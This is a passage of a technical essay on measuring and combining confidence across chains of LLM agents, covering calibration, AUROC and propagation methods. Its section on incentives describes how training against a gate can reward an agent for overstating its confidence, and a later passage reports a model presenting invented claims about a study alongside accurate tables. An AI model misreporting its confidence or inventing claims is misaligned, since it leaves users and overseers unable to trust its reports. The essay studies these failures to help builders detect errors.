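A builder can put a confidence record in MCP's free-form "_meta" field or in a tool's structured result, whose format the tool can define in advance. MCP also has a standard way for a server to request more input, for example by sending the user a form. A server could use this to ask the question about the rail passes, although MCP has no dedicated field for recording the doubt that led to it.

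The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) passes tasks between agents. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, messages and results have free-form metadata but no confidence field. Google Cloud's *Task* shows that the task as a whole also has free-form metadata but no confidence field.

Free-form fields work well enough if one team builds the whole chain. Agents from different teams need a shared definition of "confidence", since one team's values may be local and another's cumulative. Protocol extensions could provide that definition. An A2A agent can declare an extension as required, which means other software must understand and follow it. According to Aion's documentation, an extension can require particular data formats or metadata. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol adds a formal framework for extensions, according to the protocol's blog.

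Hidden states would be harder to standardise. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A assumes an agent has no access to another agent's model, memory or internal plan. A record of text and probabilities fits this assumption, but an agent running on a different model could do little with LProp's 64 numbers.

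## How well an agent's stated confidence predicts its errors

A gate can use an agent's stated confidence only if that confidence tends to be lower when the output is wrong. A confidence record can have every field it needs and still not meet this condition.

### How to produce a confidence value

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask in the prompt for a probability from 0 to 100, which the model writes next to its answer. This works with any model, including one behind a service that returns only text, and adds about one line of output per step. But the model writes this number the same way it writes any other text, so it may look plausible without being accurate. Lin and colleagues note that models tend to give high, round values.

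Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the Sorter answers with the single word "Resources", the probability of that word can serve as its confidence. For longer outputs, the builder has to combine many probabilities. One simple way, described in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), is to average the probabilities of all the tokens an agent wrote during a run, leaving out a final step that only submits the answer. A formula fitted to past runs then converts the average into a chance of success.

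Reading confidence from a model's output probabilities takes almost no extra compute, but many commercial services don't return them. The probabilities also depend on wording. If a model splits probability between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", each gets a lower probability even though both give the same answer.

Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning avoids the wording problem. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which another model can judge. Semantic entropy then measures how spread out the groups are:

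H = −Σ p_c·log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose the Researcher in the financial chain gives ten differently worded answers about Boeing's costs, six of which mean $63.1 billion and four $71.2 billion. The semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If the answers were grouped by wording instead of meaning, each would form its own group and the entropy would be 3.3 bits, the same as for ten different figures.

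Sampling requires only the model's text, but taking ten samples at each step of a 50-step run requires 500 samples. Actions are also harder to group than sentences because, as Lin and colleagues point out, two different database queries may return the same result. And an agent can't repeat a run that sends a message or deletes a file without changing the situation it is measuring.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether its output is correct. Developers train it on the hidden states recorded for outputs already marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe adds little computation and can run at every step. But a probe trained on one kind of task may not work on another. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can predict whether an agent's actions are correct in long runs with tools.

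The builder can also show the task and the output to a second model and ask how likely the output is to be right. This adds a call, and the second model has to read the input again. Its estimate is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents and found that the models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models was 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional correction of the grading.

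| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Text | One extra line | Often too high |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Depends on wording |
| Sampling and grouping | Text | One full answer per sample | Expensive, and hard to use for actions |
| Probe | Hidden states and labelled examples | Almost none after training | May not transfer to new tasks |
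| Second model | Text | One extra call | May share the first model's mistakes |

*Ways to produce a confidence value.*

Measuring agreement among repeated samples takes more compute than asking a model for its confidence, but it doesn't always predict errors better. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.79. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, by 0.03 to 0.10. In two other sets of tests, though, the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.62 to 0.75.

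### Why a gate needs discrimination

As an earlier example showed, a Sorter that gives every note the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but a gate can't use that confidence to separate right notes from wrong ones. If the Sorter gives 1,000 notes 90% confidence each and gets 900 right, a gate that stops 100 of them at random will catch about ten of the 100 errors.

Now suppose the Sorter states 98% confidence for 800 notes, of which 16 are wrong, and 58% for the other 200, of which 84 are wrong. It still gets 900 notes right and is still perfectly calibrated, but a cut-off of 85% now stops 200 notes, including 84 of the 100 errors. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

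Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. This measure is zero in both examples, so a builder can't use it to choose between the Sorters.

Correcting a real model's average confidence can also leave its errors just as hard to find. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* examined 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were right. The average confidence from token probabilities was 97%. The researchers then used temperature scaling, which makes extreme probabilities more moderate by an amount chosen to fit the data. Average confidence fell to 53%, almost exactly the success rate. But the AUROC was 0.64 before the correction and 0.62 after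 it, so the correction would not have helped a gate find the wrong decisions.

A correction of this kind changes the confidence scores but largely keeps their order. It still helps a user estimate how many errors to expect. In extreme cases, according to *Confidence Comes from Experience*, corrections bring the calibration error close to zero by making all the scores nearly the same.

### Stated confidence in long runs

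Lin and colleagues tested how stated confidence changes as an agent works. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions by looking up articles, in up to six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did the ALFWorld household chores, in up to 50 steps. At each step, the agent gave its confidence in the current action and a forecast of whether the whole task would succeed. The researchers compared the forecast with a baseline computed only from the step number and how often other runs that reached that step went on to succeed.

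| Model and task | AUROC of forecast | AUROC of step number | Forecast minus success rate, early | Forecast minus success rate, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | −9.6 points | +28.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | Above the baseline | 0.495 | +24.5 points | +60.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | −11.7 points | +42.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | +30.1 points | +83.2 points |

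*Results from Lin and colleagues. Positive gaps mean overconfidence.*

Only Gemini's forecast ranked runs clearly better than the step-number baseline. Qwen2.5-32B's small lead may be due to chance, and on ALFWorld both models' forecasts did much worse than the baseline. The baseline also had lower calibration error in all four cases, though the difference for Qwen2.5-32B may also be due to chance.

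In ALFWorld, the step number helps predict whether an agent will succeed, because successful agents finish early and failing ones keep going towards the step limit. With Qwen3.5-9B, the easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 will probably fail, but the forecasts didn't reflect this.

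In a fixed chain, every note goes through the same steps, so the step number can't show which note is wrong. It therefore doesn't matter for such a chain that the step-number baseline beat the forecasts, but the weakness of the forecasts is still a concern. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its higher forecasts of success tended to go with failure. This may be partly because the score mixes early and late steps. Llama's average forecast rose from about 60% early on to at least 83% near the end, when most of the successful runs had already finished. A gate at a fixed handoff compares outputs from the same step, where the forecasts may rank them better.

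Pooling steps also hides overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 16.6 points below its success rate at the first step and 32.0 points above it at the sixth. These errors partly cancel when the steps are pooled, which gives a calibration error of 0.125. Correcting all the forecasts with a single curve reduced this error to 0.028 but left the late forecasts almost as overconfident as before. Builders should therefore check calibration at each handoff separately.

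All four models were overconfident late in their runs. The size of this effect in a current frontier agent is uncertain, because Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts and the long runs used small open models.

### Opposite errors and the effect of tools

An agent can be overconfident about one thing and underconfident about another. Late in ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its current action was 31.1 points too low, while its forecast for the whole task was 42.0 points too high. Applying the same correction to both numbers would make one of them less accurate.

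An agent's confidence in its wrong answers also depends on the kind of tool it uses. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the small model Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence in its answers to questions it got wrong with and without tools. On HotpotQA, confidence rose from 86% without tools to 91% with a search tool, and to 97% after the researchers trained the model to use search. On a set of competition maths problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 92% with a code interpreter and 87% after training.

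Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. Their explanation is plausible, but the tasks differed as well as the tools. Even with the interpreter, the model was far too confident in its wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues describe this result as a difference between confidence about whether to call a tool and confidence in the final answer, but the experiment measured only the latter. The result suggests that an agent that looks something up may pass on a higher confidence score without being more reliable, so a builder should recheck calibration after adding a tool.

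### Recent frontier models

Sánchez's test included some of the strongest models available in September 2026. Each model answered the 41 questions three times with only the relevant documents and three times with those documents hidden among others. In the first, easier condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 answers, and 17% of them were wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more.

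The results for the harder condition show what a gate with a cut-off of 90% would have done:

| | GPT-5.6-sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a stated confidence | 123 | 118 |
| Wrong answers among them | 26 | 23 |
| Wrong answers stopped | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong answers let through | 22 | 9 |
| Right answers stopped | 1 | 23 |

*A gate at 90% confidence, calculated from Sánchez's results.*

The gate would have had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-sol's answers. For Fable 5, it would have caught most of the errors, but most of the answers it stopped would have been right. The AUROC, estimated from the same confidence bands, is about 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.70 for Fable 5.

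The test is small, and its automatic grading marked some correct answers as wrong because of their format. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but this fell to about 50% after a provisional correction to the grading. Confident errors were common, though their exact share is unclear.

OpenAI's models can do better on other tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each, then tried to settle the 87 that remained after an audit. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. Leaving out conjectures it expected to fail on probably made the rest harder to rank, so this is a fairly good result for forecasts made before any work began.

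The stated confidence of cheaper models may be a much worse predictor of their errors. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated each model's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while five models scored worse than random guessing, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

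ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But that model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for first place to three decimals. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it is not a pure measure of calibration. The gap between large and small models is more relevant to agent chains, because builders often give a narrow job like sorting to a cheap model.

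### Confidently wrong answers

Suppose the inbox contains a plan for starting a book club that is mostly a list of novels. The Sorter mistakes it for a reading list and files it under Resources with 98% confidence. The record can't pass on any doubt because the Sorter had none. An extra field for reasons or alternatives would stay empty or list options the Sorter considers implausible.

The other methods will often fail too. The probability of the word "Resources" is high, and ten samples all give the same folder, so the semantic entropy is zero. A second copy of the model would probably misread the note in the same way. A probe is more likely to catch the error, since Lin and colleagues cite evidence that hidden states can contain signs of an error that don't appear in the text. But it would need training examples that resemble this mistake.

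The ALFWorld runs suggest that confident errors are common. At the step where an agent made its first mistake, its average confidence in the action was 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 84% for Llama. Other figures from the study imply that their average confidence over the first ten steps was roughly 74% and 85%, respectively. When they first went wrong, Qwen was therefore more confident than usual, and Llama was about as confident as usual.

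Good calibration doesn't help the gate find the error, but it lets the user estimate how many errors to expect. If the Sorter is well calibrated, about two in every 100 notes it sorts with 98% confidence will be wrong, and the user may accept that. But in Sánchez's harder condition, GPT-5.6-sol was wrong on 19% of the answers to which it gave at least 90% confidence. A builder therefore can't rely on a cut-off of 90% or higher without first checking how often such answers are right.

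Catching a confident error requires evidence that the agent didn't have or didn't use. A list of current projects that includes "book club" would expose the Sorter's mistake, however confident the Sorter was. Sánchez argues for "receipts", which link each claim to a document that someone else can check. In one session, Fable 5 presented accurate tables alongside three invented claims about the study's design, with no obvious difference in tone. This is one incident, but a single confidence score for the whole response would not have distinguished the accurate tables from the invented claims.

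### Incentives to overstate confidence

Some overconfidence may come from how developers grade and train models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1+c), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

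Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards based only on correctness encouraged guessing and made calibration worse. In their own experiments, training with such rewards raised confidence in wrong answers for the model that used search but lowered it for the model that used a code interpreter. These rewards ignore confidence, so whether it rises or falls may depend on the task.

A gate can create a stronger incentive to overstate confidence. Suppose a developer trains the Sorter inside the full chain and gives one point for each note that ends up correctly filed and linked, and nothing if the chain stops. For a note with a 51% chance of belonging in Resources, the Sorter earns 0.51 points on average by reporting high confidence and nothing by reporting low confidence, which stops the chain. It therefore does best by always reporting high confidence, even when the chance is only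 10%.

Lin and colleagues also warn that a policy may learn to report lower uncertainty without fixing the cause, though they infer this from the reward and have not observed it. Even without training, a builder who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the fewest halts is selecting for overconfidence.

### Training agents to report honest confidence

Developers can reward honesty as well. One option is to subtract the squared error of the stated confidence q from the reward for a correct answer:

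reward = y − λ(q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much the confidence counts. An agent whose chance of being right is p does best by stating q = p.

When λ = 1, this reward gives an agent little reason to try hard questions. An honest agent earns p² on average, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns only 0.09 points, while a deliberately bad answer with 0% confidence earns zero. When Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward, its AUROC on one question set rose to 0.94, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. The agent's confidence predicted its errors very well because it was giving more answers that it marked as wrong.

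Their alternative guarantees that any right answer earns more than any wrong one. A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1−q)²), and a wrong one loses β₂q². The best confidence to state is then:

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1−p))

This equals p only if β₁ and β₂ are the same, so a developer who gives them different values would again teach the agent to overstate or understate its confidence.

The method worked fairly well on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell by 23% to 59% and AUROC rose from 0.55–0.67 to 0.64–0.74. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. The models remained overconfident, and the study didn't test the method on much larger ones.

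### Recalibration from past runs

A builder who can't retrain the model can still correct its confidence using held-out labelled runs. Lin and colleagues found that 25 labelled HotpotQA runs improved calibration in about three quarters of their repeated tests, and 200 runs almost always did. More labels didn't improve how well confidence ranked the runs. With Llama on ALFWorld, the correction brought the calibration error below 0.001 by giving nearly every run a confidence of about 11%. The AUROC was 0.498, about the same as chance, so the corrected confidence was useless for deciding which runs to stop.

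A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses information that the stated number lacks. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from the token probabilities of an agent's whole run, such as how confidence changed between steps and how unstable it was within a step. They then trained a simple statistical model on labelled runs to learn which features were associated with success.

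| Test | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.655 → 0.752 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.593 → 0.706 |
| HLE (very difficult questions from many fields) | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.614 → 0.644 |

*Stated confidence → the best version of the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*.*

The ranking improved on all three tests but remained poor on HLE, even though the calibration error there had almost disappeared. The method needs token probabilities, so it cannot be used with many commercial models. Builders may need fewer new labels than they expect, because a version trained on several datasets had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, a set of agent tasks outside its training data.

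Confidence scores that rank answers well overall may still not help an agent choose between several answers to one question. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites evidence that well-calibrated methods often do this poorly. The Sorter could therefore be good at identifying difficult notes but poor at choosing between Projects and Resources for any one of them. Identifying difficult notes is enough for a gate, but a record with weighted alternatives also requires choosing well between categories.

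In the note-taking crew, the user's corrections could supply the labels. But if the user reviews only the notes that the gate stops, the labels will include none of the confident errors, and the recalibrated confidence scores will still be too high for the notes that the gate lets through. The user would also have to check a random sample of those notes.

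## How confidence from several steps can be combined

A confidence score usually describes one step, but the user wants to know whether the final result is right. Suppose the Researcher in a financial chain is 95% confident in a cost figure. The Analyst is 80% confident in the growth rate it calculates from that figure, and the Writer is 95% confident that its sentence reports the growth rate correctly. A gate that checks only the Writer's score ignores the Analyst's lower confidence in the growth rate.

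| Rule | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| Use the last agent's confidence | 95% |
| Take the average | 90% |
| Take the lowest | 80% |
| Multiply | 72% |

*Four ways to combine confidences of 95%, 80% and 95%.*

If every step has to be right and no agent repairs earlier mistakes, the chain can't be more reliable than its weakest step, so 95% and 90% are both too high. The lowest value is correct only if the other two agents never fail when the Analyst succeeds. The product is correct if each agent's confidence is its chance of being right when all earlier agents were right. But developers usually check calibration over all cases, and the product can be wrong even if every agent is perfectly calibrated in that sense.

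### Two calibrated steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues prove that the confidence of each step, even when perfectly calibrated, isn't enough to calculate how likely the whole chain is to be right. Their example is a chain of two steps that both depend on the same fair coin. Each agent always reports 50% confidence and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the chain is right 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never right if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. A formula that uses only the two reported confidences gives the same result in both cases.

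The contradiction in the heads-and-tails case depends on what counts as a correct step. If a step counts as correct only when the chain can still succeed afterwards, the first step is never correct, because its success guarantees that the second will fail. Its 50% confidence is then badly calibrated, and the contradiction disappears. However, an agent would have to predict the rest of the chain to apply this definition.

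If the three agents' confidences in the financial example are accurate, their chances of error add up to 30%, so at most 30% of cases contain an error. At least 20% do, because the Analyst alone is wrong that often. The chain is therefore right in 70% to 80% of cases, however the errors are linked. For ten steps at 90% confidence each, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 90%, which is almost useless.

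### Overconfident steps and linked errors

Overconfident agents make the product of their stated confidences too high, and the effect grows with each step. If ten agents each state 95% but are right 90% of the time, the product is 60% when it should be 35%. The product is too low when the agents' errors tend to occur in the same cases, as explained earlier.

Lin and colleagues separated the effects of overconfidence and linked errors using chains of four unrelated questions. When the model answered maths problems in a shared conversation, the product of its stated confidences averaged 84.0%, twice its actual success rate of 42.0%. Overconfidence raised the estimate by 46.8 percentage points, and linked errors offset only 4.8 of those points.

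The balance was different in ALFWorld, where linked errors alone made the product of the real accuracies 13 points too low after 20 steps. The agents' confidence in their individual actions was also too low, so both distortions probably lowered the product. A builder therefore can't assume that the product will always be too high or always too low.

The product can still help with ranking. On HotpotQA, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the agent's own forecast for the whole task. In ALFWorld, the figures for Qwen3.5-9B were 0.73 and 0.53. However, a running product shrinks with every step, so in ALFWorld it partly reflected the step number, which doesn't help in a fixed chain.

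### PropUQ-MAS

The product also ignores repair. PropUQ-MAS, a method developed by Liu and colleagues, takes repair into account by asking each agent how much it relied on its input. In a chain, it works like this:

1. When an agent finishes, the system estimates the agent's local uncertainty u, the chance that it made a mistake of its own. The estimate can come from the agent's stated confidence or from token probabilities.
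2. The system asks the agent to what extent its output accepts the message it received, from 0 (rejects it) to 1 (reuses it). The answer is the acceptance score α.
3. The system calculates the total risk of error as r = 1 − (1−u)(1−α·s), where s is the total risk for the previous agent's output. For the first agent, r is simply u.

This is the recursive formula for repair from an earlier section, with values for each case instead of averages. If an agent reads several messages, the formula includes one factor of (1−α·s) for each message. The method needs no training and produces a risk estimate at every step while the chain is still running.

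In the financial example, the Researcher's risk is 5%. If the Analyst fully accepts the cost figure, the risk for the growth rate is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24%. If the Writer also fully accepts its input, the final risk is 28%, the same as under the product rule. If the Writer's acceptance score is 0.5 instead, the final risk is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.24), or 16%.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, one third of 36 penguins swim away and "another one-third" go into a cave. The first agent correctly plans to subtract 12 twice, which leaves 12. The next agent suggests that "another one-third" might mean a third of the remaining 24, and states a local uncertainty of 75%. The other two agents adopt this reading, and the last one gives the wrong answer, 16, with a local uncertainty of only 10%. PropUQ-MAS calculates a total risk of 74%.

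The method works here because the agent that introduced the error reported high uncertainty. If that agent had reported an uncertainty of 10%, the final risk would have been 37%, and a gate that stops outputs with a risk above 50% would have let the answer through.

### Results for PropUQ-MAS

Liu and colleagues tested the method on chains of a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, using small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

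| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.65 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.58 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.43 → 0.61 | 0.60 → 0.79 | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.59 → 0.76 |

*AUROC of the solver's stated confidence alone → AUROC with PropUQ-MAS.*

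The solver's stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.68, and PropUQ-MAS raised this to 0.50 to 0.79. With token probabilities in place of stated confidence, the AUROC rose in 10 of the 12 combinations and fell in the other two, both with Qwen3-14B. Larger models may benefit less if their last agent is better at noticing upstream errors, but the study doesn't test this.

A gate also needs good confidence estimates for the steps before the last one. On 300 MedQA questions, GPT-5.5 judged whether the critic's and refiner's outputs contained serious errors. PropUQ-MAS raised the AUROC for detecting these errors from 0.75 to 0.79 for the critic and from 0.67 to 0.79 for the refiner.

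The acceptance scores contributed very little to these gains. Fixing them all at 1 lowered the AUROC for chains of Qwen3-8B by only 0.004 to 0.008. In a chain, this simpler version just multiplies the agents' stated confidences. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from including the earlier agents' confidences, which a builder can do without acceptance scores.

One reason may be that the scores are self-reported, and an agent may not know how much it relied on its input. They also don't quite measure what the formula needs, which is how often an agent accepts an input that is wrong. Suppose the Writer accepts every correct growth rate and half of the wrong ones. When it accepts one, it will report a score near 1, and PropUQ-MAS will carry forward the full 24% risk. But the Writer's acceptance is some evidence that the growth rate is right. By Bayes' rule, the risk is now:

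(0.24 × 0.5) / (0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76) ≈ 14%

A builder with labelled cases could instead measure how often each agent accepts wrong and correct inputs.

The formula also assumes that an agent's own mistakes are independent of the errors it inherits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading message could make an agent both more likely to accept it and more likely to reason badly. They report how well the method ranks outputs but not how well it is calibrated, so a calculated risk of 16% can't be read as a 16% chance of error until the builder has compared calculated risks with real results.

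### SAUP and the weighting of steps

Doubt at one step may matter more than the same doubt at another. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties of N steps with a weight for each:

U = √((1/N)·Σ(WᵢUᵢ)²)

Here Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, and its weight Wᵢ is higher if the agent seems to have gone off course. A small language model scores how well the steps so far fit the question and how well each action's result fits the action. A statistical model, trained on runs the researchers labelled by hand, uses these scores to estimate whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course.

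SAUP assumes that an agent making mistakes drifts away from its question. This is plausible for an agent that searches the web, but the Sorter can misfile a note without doing anything that looks irrelevant.

The weights helped much more in some tests than in others. With Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA, the AUROC was 0.56 for the same uncertainty measure without propagation, 0.63 when all steps had equal weights and 0.78 with the learned weights. A version that used the relevance scores directly, with no hand-labelled runs, reached 0.81. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, all four methods scored between 0.77 and 0.79.

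The formula averages over steps, so the result is a score rather than a probability. With equal weights, the financial example scores 0.12. If the builder adds seven more steps with 95% confidence each, the score improves to 0.08, even though the product of the confidences falls from 72% to 50%. This doesn't matter when a builder compares outputs of the same chain, but it would make a long chain look safer than a short one.

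### UProp and inherited uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of a decision into a new part and an inherited part. For the second decision in a chain:

H(Y₂) = H(Y₂|Y₁) + I(Y₂;Y₁)

H(Y₂) is the entropy of the second decision, Y₂, over many repetitions of the whole chain. H(Y₂|Y₁) is the entropy that remains once the first decision, Y₁, is known. The mutual information I(Y₂;Y₁) is the part of H(Y₂) that comes from the first decision.

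Suppose the Sorter chooses between two folders with chances of 51% and 49%, and the Connector always makes one set of links for Resources and another for Projects. Once the folder is fixed, the Connector's choice is certain, so the new uncertainty is zero. Measuring only the Connector would therefore show no uncertainty. But over many runs the links vary as much as the folder does, and the inherited uncertainty is almost one bit.

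An exact calculation would require continuing the chain from every possible earlier decision. UProp reduces this work by sampling ten outputs at each step, continuing from only one, and repeating the whole run ten times. A five-step chain still needs 500 outputs, compared with five for a single ordinary run.

UProp avoids running the alternatives by assuming that similar decisions lead to similar next steps, and it measures similarity by comparing text. Two payment commands that differ by one digit look almost identical but may send money to different people. The final formula also estimates inherited uncertainty only from how much the earlier decisions vary. If the choice of folder was close, a note's date would therefore inherit as much uncertainty from that choice as the links do, even though the date doesn't depend on the folder.

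Duan and colleagues compared UProp with seven simpler measures, averaged over all steps. Across five models, UProp's average AUROC was 0.77 on tasks in a Linux operating system and 0.63 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.75 and 0.59 for the best simpler measure. After the first few steps, inherited uncertainty made up most of the total, partly because the formula adds another inherited term for every earlier step.

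Neither SAUP nor UProp did well when Shi and colleagues tested them on handoffs in which the second agent couldn't see the first agent's evidence. On StrategyQA, SAUP had an AUROC of 0.51 with both models, and UProp had 0.46 with one and 0.52 with the other. On BoolQ, all the scores were between 0.55 and 0.60. These tests used different models from the original studies, and Shi and colleagues were comparing the methods with their own. But this setting is closer to an agent chain than one in which a single agent remembers all its steps.

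### Bayesian networks over stages

A Bayesian network can represent how each stage of a chain depends on the others. It can also trace a doubtful result back to the stage that probably caused it. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. A planner decides what to look for, an evaluator judges the evidence, and a generator writes the answer.

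Their network treats the whole run as failed if any stage fails. If the stages are independent, this is equivalent to the product rule. The researchers tested it with two older OpenAI models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks.

| Test and model | Planner | Evaluator | Generator | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
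| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

*AUROC of each stage's confidence signal and of the network, from Donaldson and colleagues.*

The network slightly outperformed the generator's signal on HotpotQA, but with only 200 questions the difference may be due to chance. On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's signals were worse than guessing and made the combined estimate worse than the generator's alone. The network also greatly overestimated the risk of failure there, with a calibration error of 0.48 to 0.49. Donaldson and colleagues point out that their rule gives every stage's signal equal weight, even when one is unreliable.

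A network could learn such weights, and the links between stages, from labelled runs, but it would need enough runs in which each stage failed. In any case, a builder should check each agent's signal separately before combining them, because including a signal with an AUROC of 0.41, below the 0.5 of random guessing, is worse than leaving it out.

### Guarantees for a whole chain

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The builder sets the score cut-off for including an answer by checking how the model scored the right answers in a separate batch of labelled cases. The guarantee holds if new cases come from the same source as that batch.

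For the Sorter, a note with a 99/1 choice might get a set containing only Resources, while a note with a 51/49 choice would get a set containing both folders. The size of the set then shows the amount of doubt. However, the guarantee holds on average over all notes, not for each note.

Guarantees for separate steps combine into a weaker guarantee for the whole chain. If each of ten steps has a 95% guarantee, its set may miss the right answer in up to 5% of runs. In the worst case, the misses all fall in different runs, so half of the runs contain one and the chain's guarantee is only 50%. With 20 steps, the guarantee falls to zero. The builder could restore 95% for ten steps by requiring 99.5% at each, but the sets would be larger, and each step would need at least 199 labelled cases instead of 19.

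Lin and colleagues describe a method by Kotte (2026) that sets the cut-offs for all stages jointly, so that the guarantee covers the whole pipeline. A simple way to do something similar is to record, for each labelled run, the lowest score that any step assigned to its correct answer. The builder then chooses a cut-off that 95% of these lowest scores meet. This accounts for linked errors because a run in which three steps go wrong together counts only once.

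A joint guarantee still requires each labelled run to include the right answer for every step. The Connector's right answer may be hard to define when the Sorter has chosen the wrong folder. The guarantee can also fail once agents act on the sets, because their actions change the inputs to later steps.

### Estimates from few labelled runs

A builder with no labelled runs can multiply the agents' local confidences and check the outputs with the lowest products first. The builder shouldn't enter the product in a confidence record as a probability, since the agents may be overconfident. The lowest single confidence is also worth passing on, because it shows which step is most in doubt.

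If a builder has some labelled runs, predicting the final result directly usually works better than estimating how the steps are linked. In a ten-step chain with 90% accuracy at each step, only about 39 of 100 runs reach the last step without an error, and only those runs can be used to measure the last agent on correct input. Predicting the final result uses all 100 runs and needs only one label for each.

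Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns several numbers into a probability, to their four-question chains, using the mean, minimum, maximum and product of the step confidences, along with the number of steps.

| Questions | One step's confidence | Product | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, shared conversation | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| Maths, separate conversations | 0.184 | 0.528 | 0.039 |
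| Trivia, shared conversation | 0.159 | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| Trivia, separate conversations | 0.203 | 0.466 | 0.175 |

*Calibration error for single answers and for whole chains, from Lin and colleagues.*

Multiplying the confidences made the calibration error two to three times as large, and the fitted formula removed most of that error. The formula includes no information about how errors are linked, so it mainly corrected the model's overconfidence.

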